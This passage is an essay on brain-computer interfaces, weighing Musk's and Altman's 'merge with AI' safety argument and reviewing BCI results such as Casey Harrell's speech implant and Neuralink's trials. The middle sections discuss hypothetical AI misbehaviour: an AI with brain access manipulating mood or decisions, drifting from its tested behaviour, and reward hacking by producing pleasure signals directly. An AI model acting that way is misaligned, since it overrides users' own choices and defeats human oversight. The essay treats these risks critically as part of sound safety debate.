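Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, takes a position between the two. Every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist unmeasured. Jiang therefore expects real gains from better implants, with diminishing returns. More electrodes let a computer detect more brain activity, but much of that activity is not anything the person means to express. A decoder might pick up a word the user is only considering, or an emotion they have not decided to reveal. The user has to recognise and approve the decoded content before it counts as communication, and approving it takes time.

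This matters more for safety than for typing. An AI that waited for a person's approval could act only as fast as the person could decide. If it acted on brain signals without waiting, it could run much faster, but the person would no longer be deciding what it did.

It is also unclear that controlling an AI requires a fast channel. At 10 bits per second, ten seconds of speech can pick out one instruction from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities. That is enough to tell an AI what to do, provided that it understands the instruction and is disposed to follow it. Checking what the AI has done is harder, because there may be far too much to read. But Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, and the slow part is making sense of the information. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly doubted that healthy people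 would gain enough from implants to justify the surgery when they could get most of the benefits from a screen.

Merging would also have to come in time. Musk did not want superintelligence to arrive too far ahead of it, and guessed in 2017 that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years. Ramez Naam, whose proposal for sharing feelings Keiper had mocked, told Wait But Why that it might take fifty years before people without disabilities began to get implants. In early 2026 Neuralink was still implanting its devices in people with paralysis or ALS, and Blania said none of the existing approaches was on a path to what he wanted. OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research in bioengineering and neuroscience. If merging depends on help from very capable AI, people will need some other way to keep that AI safe in the meantime.

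### Would the AI want what you want?

Even if the implant works and is as fast as Musk hopes, he still has to explain why the AI would share its owner's goals. He does so by analogy with the brain. The limbic system, an older set of structures, drives urges such as hunger and lust. The cortex is much more intelligent, yet most of its effort goes to satisfying those urges. Musk sees computers as a third layer that could serve the other two in the same way, with humans providing the "source of will".

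It's an appealing picture, but the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die with it. Musk's third layer would be an AI that a company had trained and that ran in the cloud, and it could carry on without its owner.

The cortex is also a worrying model for an AI that is meant to serve us. Musk's main example is sex, which he points out people mostly have for pleasure and only occasionally to reproduce. The cortex has learned to satisfy the urge while avoiding reproduction, which is what the urge evolved to produce. An AI with access to the brain could go further and produce the satisfaction directly. Deep brain stimulation already alters mood in some patients, and a person whose AI kept them contented this way might not object.

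A fast connection between a person and an AI would not give them the same goals. People would not need to merge with an AI that already had good goals to be safe from it, and merging with one that had bad goals would give it direct access to their brains. A defender of merging could reply that constant contact would let people notice and correct bad behaviour sooner. That would be a real advantage, but only if people could follow what the AI was doing and it was not changing how they thought.

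To show that the merge has already begun, Altman says in his post that phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He had become badly addicted to the internet himself and was angry and unhappy more often. In all of these examples the machine influences the person, so they are an odd basis for hoping that a closer connection would keep human goals in charge.

Implants could make this influence harder to spot. Musk expects that when your AI solves a problem you will say "I got it", just as you say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why article, found this convincing one evening but had lost his grasp of it by the next day. If Musk is right about how merging would feel, a merged person who adopted one of the AI's goals would think it was their own, as Delgado's patient did with his movements.

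*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on an MIT website, describes how this could happen with devices already in development. Some implants for depression read signs of a patient's mood and adjust the stimulation to match. The essay argues that there is no practical obstacle between stabilising a mood in this way and nudging someone's decisions. A system that keeps learning could also drift from its tested behaviour without anyone noticing, or a hacker could take it over. The essay supports BCIs for patients and proposes sensible safeguards, such as reading only from brain areas that control movement, sending only simple commands out of the device, and keeping stimulation within limits that doctors have approved. Each of these safeguards would hinder merging, which needs large amounts of information to flow in both directions.

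Musk also makes an argument about who controls AI, which does not depend on the AI becoming part of anyone. He fears that a small group could monopolise AI, and thinks that billions of people with AI extensions would keep one another in check, as a planet full of Supermen would. Spreading power this way is a reasonable goal, but his argument assumes that defending yourself with a powerful AI is about as easy as attacking someone else with one. The goal also doesn't require surgery, because people can share access to AI through the phones and laptops that Musk says have already made us cyborgs. And if a few companies ran the AI behind everyone's implants, those companies would have much of the power he wants to spread.

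People might not have much choice about merging with machines. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) described investors who expect that humans will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The New Atlantis had predicted this sort of pressure for enhancement in general. People who adopt a safety measure because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage will find it hard to give up if it goes wrong.

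### Would you still be there?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements. Its Hive Mind chip lets customers experience the innermost thoughts of the people they love, much as Naam proposed. Schneider asks whether a customer who bought enough of these products would still be the same person or would have been replaced by someone else.

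Many enthusiasts for merging, including Kurzweil, believe that a person is essentially a pattern of information, so you can survive a change of material as long as the pattern continues. Schneider points out that this view makes radical enhancement more dangerous, because changing the pattern enough would end you. Ordinary learning also changes the pattern, and nobody thinks that ends a person. People who hold this view therefore need to explain which changes a person can survive, and Schneider doesn't think they have a principled way to do so.

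The obvious reply is that people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty and survive it because the change is gradual. This seems right for modest implants, but it is less reassuring about Kurzweil's millionfold increase, after which the original mind would be a tiny part of whatever was doing the thinking. The new being might still inherit the old person's goals, so Musk's safety argument could hold even if the person did not survive, but merging would not have protected that person.

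Schneider also warns that nobody knows whether a chip can support conscious experience. She suggests testing this by temporarily replacing a small part of a person's brain with a chip and asking whether anything is missing from their experience. This worry barely applies to Musk's plan as he describes it, which adds a layer and leaves the rest of the brain alone. It would become urgent if people began to replace the slower parts of their brains.

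### More modest proposals

AI safety researchers have not generally adopted Musk's plan. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if we needed brain surgery to survive our own inventions, we had probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

Brain recordings might help with that learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, surveys ways neuroscience could contribute, including training AI systems partly on data from human brains. This is much more modest than merging, since volunteers could provide the data in a laboratory and no one else would need brain surgery. But it is hard to decide which signals to trust. Jiang notes that a classifier may identify a preference before it becomes a position the person would be willing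 to state. People reject many of their impulses on reflection, so an AI that learned from those impulses could serve them badly. An AI that learned to produce a particular brain signal, such as the one that accompanies pleasure, might simply find the quickest way to produce it.

Another proposal is to make people smarter so they can do better safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that augmented humans might solve the problem that present researchers cannot. This proposal avoids the weakest part of Musk's argument, because the AI does not have to become part of anyone. But it depends on improving people's judgment, which a faster connection to a computer may not do. Musk told Wait But Why that he chose implants over genetics because a child takes twenty years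 to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". Without the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, implants may be too slow as well, and the people building AI could also use them.

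## How Keiper's technical judgments have held up

Keiper would not predict whether the future transhumanists imagine would arrive, but he made many predictions about devices, and researchers can now check them against twenty years of results. He was usually right about what would take a long time, but did worse when he doubted that something was possible at all.

### One working finger

Keiper expected that "for years to come" a patient who could move a single finger would have more control over the world than any BCI could offer. He was right for well over a decade. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that in 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford University study reached 3.7 bits per second with a cursor, four times the previous record.

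Progress sped up once researchers began decoding attempted speech instead of asking patients to pick out letters. The participant in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), who had ALS, produced 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. But the decoder got nearly a quarter of the words wrong, too many for most conversations.

Nature Medicine published a much more convincing result in June 2026. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS, whom UC Davis Health (2026) names as Casey Harrell. He could move his eyes and, slightly, his neck, but only expert listeners could understand his speech. In 2023 the neurosurgeon David Brandman placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's motor cortex that coordinates speech.

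When Harrell tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely ones. The words appear on a screen, and the computer can read them out in a voice modelled on the one he had before ALS. Harrell rates each sentence and can correct it by looking at on-screen buttons or moving a cursor. Because brain signals drift from day to day, the system keeps retraining itself on what he has said.

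At first Harrell could use the system only with a research assistant present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. After nine months, a change to the terms of the trial let his carers connect the system without help. His average rose to 9.5 hours, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Over nearly two years he spent more than 3,800 hours on it at home, communicated 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, or 280 characters a minute at five characters to a word, which is about 120 times the speed Keiper quoted for Farwell and Donchin's speller.

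The reported accuracy of more than 99% comes from tests in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, making sounds as he did so, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring and came to prefer, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. In his own conversations, he rated 53.3% of sentences completely correct at the first attempt, corrected another 12.9%, and called 26.1% mostly correct, including "He was also creating a video game for killer whales". He marked strictly, though, counting a missing plural as an error, and he often ran several sentences together, which gave the decoder more chances to make a mistake.

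Card and colleagues studied only one person, and speeds in other studies have been lower. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting to move their fingers. One reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words according to Mass General Brigham.

Harrell can now communicate faster than most people type with one finger, so Keiper's comparison no longer holds for communication. It holds up better as a claim about control over the world. Unlike a finger, the implant required surgery and works only in the house, because its computers fill a wheeled cart that cannot leave. Harrell's carers also need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, which plugs into sockets on his skull. On a screen, the implant was much better than an eye tracker at selecting small squares (2.9 bits per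 second against 0.8), but worse at selecting large ones (1.7 against 2.6).

### Loose threads and missing electrodes

Keiper wrote that most implants "don't work very well after a few months in a real brain". Harrell's still worked well after 19 months, when more than 90% of the electrodes in each of his four arrays were detecting active neurons.

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016, and used a computer by tapping a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant is wireless, as Keiper had expected implants to become. In his first research session Arbaugh moved a cursor at 4.6 bits per second, which Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports as a world record for a brain-computer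 interface.

Then some of the threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain. He put the share at 85% in Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, and his best daily speed dropped to about 2 bits per second. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the implant, but the company preferred to avoid another operation. Its engineers instead made the software more sensitive to the combined signals of many neurons and better at turning those signals into movement. Arbaugh then reached 8.0 bits per second, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using an ordinary mouse.

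Musk said that only 10–15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, or about 100 to 150. Matthew Nagle had 96 electrodes in 2004 and could do far less with them. The two implants differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that better decoding has mattered at least as much as extra electrodes. Keiper had listed decoding among his obstacles, and it turned out to be the one that engineers could improve without further surgery.

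For the second recipient, known as Alex, the surgical team reduced brain movement during the operation and narrowed the gap beneath the implant. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on Alex reported no thread retraction, although Popular Science reported that only 39% of the electrodes were working.

Later users have been faster. By January 2026 some had passed 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In October Jin (2026) reported in a Russian news article, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, that Neuralink had trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that its users could now move a cursor faster than healthy people. The cursor can also "teleport", presumably by jumping to where the software predicts the user wants it. If so, some of the speed comes from the software's predictions.

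The number of implant recipients has grown quickly. Neuralink had seven users in June 2025, when Neurotech Reports (2025) noted that it was still far behind Blackrock Neurotech, the maker of Harrell's electrodes. It had 21 in January 2026. Its most recent figure, from November 2026, is "30+ participants", according to a company announcement quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

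Keiper was too optimistic about hardware in one respect. He predicted that implants with thousands of electrodes "will be tested in the next few years". In 2019, Neuralink described a system with 3,072 electrodes that had been tested in rats. In 2024, Precision Neuroscience laid 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, but only briefly, during an operation. The implants that Harrell and Arbaugh live with have far fewer.

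### Arms and hands

Keiper found it "hard to see how" any descendant of the BCIs of 2006 could ever control a robotic limb with all 29 degrees of freedom of a human arm and hand.

Andrew Schwartz, whose monkey had fed itself with a robotic arm, went on to work with people. *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia* (Collinger et al., 2013), which he coauthored, describes a woman with two 96-electrode implants who learned to control seven dimensions of a robotic arm at once. Three were for the position of the hand, three for its orientation, and one for opening and closing it. The team later replaced the simple grasp with four separate hand movements, bringing the total to ten dimensions, which is impressive but only about a third of what Keiper said a natural limb requires.

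Keiper also pointed out that a patient who can only watch a robotic hand will struggle to tell how tightly it is gripping a Fabergé egg. Flesher and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*. Sensors in the robotic hand triggered electrical stimulation of the part of the participant's brain that registers touch. With this feedback, he took about 10 seconds to pick up and move an object, compared with about 21 seconds when he relied on sight.

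Neuralink's demonstrations have been simpler. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes Alex playing rock-paper-scissors with a robotic hand and moving the hand of a Tesla humanoid robot. Another participant has fed himself with a robotic arm. In July 2026 the company showed people steering wheelchairs, which Keiper had thought plausible. BASENOR's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds* collected the company's posts.

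Keiper's doubt about dexterity has held up so far. Nobody has used a BCI to control close to 29 degrees of freedom, and rock-paper-scissors needs only three hand shapes. But "ever" was a strong word to use on the evidence of two BrainGate patients and some monkeys. His suggestion that a computer in the hand could handle the details looks better now than it did then, because a user who only has to choose the cup needs to send very little information.

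### Mood and memory

Keiper wrote that several patients given deep brain stimulation for mental illness "have been helped, although none has been cured". He also thought it "all but impossible" to run blind studies of brain implants. He was wrong about that, because surgeons can implant the device in every patient and leave some of the stimulators switched off without telling anyone which.

In controlled trials of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, the early promise mostly disappeared. Dougherty and colleagues (2015) tested 30 patients for 16 weeks in *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*. About 20% responded with the current on and 14% with it off. In *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) tested stimulation of a different part of the brain in 90 patients. After six months, 20%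 of the treated group had responded, compared with 17% of the control group. Roughly half the patients had improved after two years, but by then all of them were receiving stimulation, so it is unknown how many would have improved without it.

A Dutch trial was more encouraging. Bergfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Anterior Limb of the Internal Capsule*, spent up to a year adjusting the settings for each of 25 patients, and ten responded. Sixteen of the 25 then had one period with the stimulator on and another with it off, in random order and without knowing which was which. Their depression was markedly worse with it off. The earlier trials may have failed because they allowed too little time to find the right settings. But starting with up to a year of adjustment also favors the treatment, and the trial was small, so Keiper's cautious summary was about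 right.

He was equally careful about Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, who hoped to build a chip that could do the work of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming long-term memories. In 2006 Berger's team was still analysing slices of rat brain. Keiper asked, "Will Berger's approach work?" and left the question open.

Berger and his colleagues have since tried a hippocampal prosthesis in people, with some success. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded neurons while each patient memorised images, then built a model that used the activity of one group of hippocampal cells to predict how the next group would fire when the patient formed a memory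 successfully. During later tests they stimulated the cells in the predicted pattern. Performance improved by 37% on a short-term memory task and by 35% when patients had to recognise images after a longer delay.

This result is real, but it is a long way from a replacement hippocampus. Only a few patients took part, the electrodes were temporary, and a computer outside the head did the calculations. The method strengthens a pattern that the patient's own brain produces, so it doesn't give anyone the "editorial control over our memories" that Keiper mentioned as a subject of speculation.

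### Birbaumer's locked-in patients

Niels Birbaumer's reputation has suffered since Keiper described his work. In 2017 he and his colleagues reported in PLOS Biology that four patients who could no longer move even their eyes had answered yes-or-no questions. The team used infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the patients' brains. The computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalysed the data and could not reproduce the result. In 2019 the German Research Foundation concluded that Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct, citing incomplete recordings and data among its reasons. The journal retracted the paper that year, but Birbaumer stood by his findings.

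The retracted paper concerned different patients and a different technique from those in Keiper's essay. Hans-Peter Salzmann used EEG, and one of his letters appeared in Nature in 1999. The case of Elias Musiris, who could not even blink, is harder to judge because it rests on a magazine profile. The misconduct finding is a good reason to want better evidence, though it does not show that the profile was wrong.

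In 2022, Chaudhary and colleagues, including Birbaumer, reported in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that a completely locked-in man with ALS had spelled out sentences by using his brain signals to raise or lower the pitch of a tone. He had two implants and managed about one character a minute. Communication in this state therefore seems possible, regardless of what happened with Musiris, though confirmation from an independent team would strengthen the evidence considerably.

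### What the implants read

Arbaugh's implant reads only his attempted movements, which he uses to move a cursor. To consult a chatbot, he opens it on his laptop and reads the answer as anyone else would. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine cover story about him, *The Merge*, is therefore misleading when it presents him as the closest thing we have to a cyborg, with AI "fused right into his brain".

Harrell's system comes closer to merging, because a language model helps to choose his words. But the sentence about killer whales shows how separate he and the computer remain. The computer produced something Harrell had not quite meant, and he saw it on the screen and marked it down. Delgado's patient could not do the same with the movements the electrode caused.

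Both implants restore a broken connection between intention and action, which is very good evidence that a computer can stand in for a damaged nerve or muscle. Merging in Musk's sense would require a computer to take part in forming the intention, and cursor speed tests don't measure that. Devices that stimulate the brain are more relevant because they can change what a person feels or remembers. Their results are much weaker, though, and no patient in these trials shared a thought with a machine.

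### Healthy people

Keiper saw no reason to believe that anyone would use deep brain stimulation to increase creativity "for the foreseeable future". There is still no well-documented case of a healthy person receiving a brain implant to improve an ability.

One healthy person did get an implant for another reason, and he was a researcher Keiper had written about. In 2014 Philip Kennedy, the inventor of the glass cone electrode, was short of patients and wanted speech recordings from someone who could still talk, so he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain. He woke up unable to speak properly but recovered. He got some of the data he wanted, but surgeons later had to remove much of the hardware because the wound would not heal.

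Companies intend to go further. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved safe in patients. Merge Labs hopes eventually to sell to everyone. For now, regulators limit Neuralink to medical research. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman points out that the implant remains investigational and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

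If the regulator approved a BCI for ALS, a surgeon could in principle offer it to someone in good health, because American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the regulator did not review. Keiper's question about how long "last resort" would keep its meaning would then become a practical one.

Keiper's own example, vagus nerve stimulation for depression, turned out less alarmingly than he feared. In 2007 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, refused to pay for it because it was not satisfied that the treatment worked, and the huge market Cyberonics had hoped for did not materialise. Insurers are unlikely to pay for enhancement devices either, but that is a weaker barrier because some healthy people could pay for the devices themselves.
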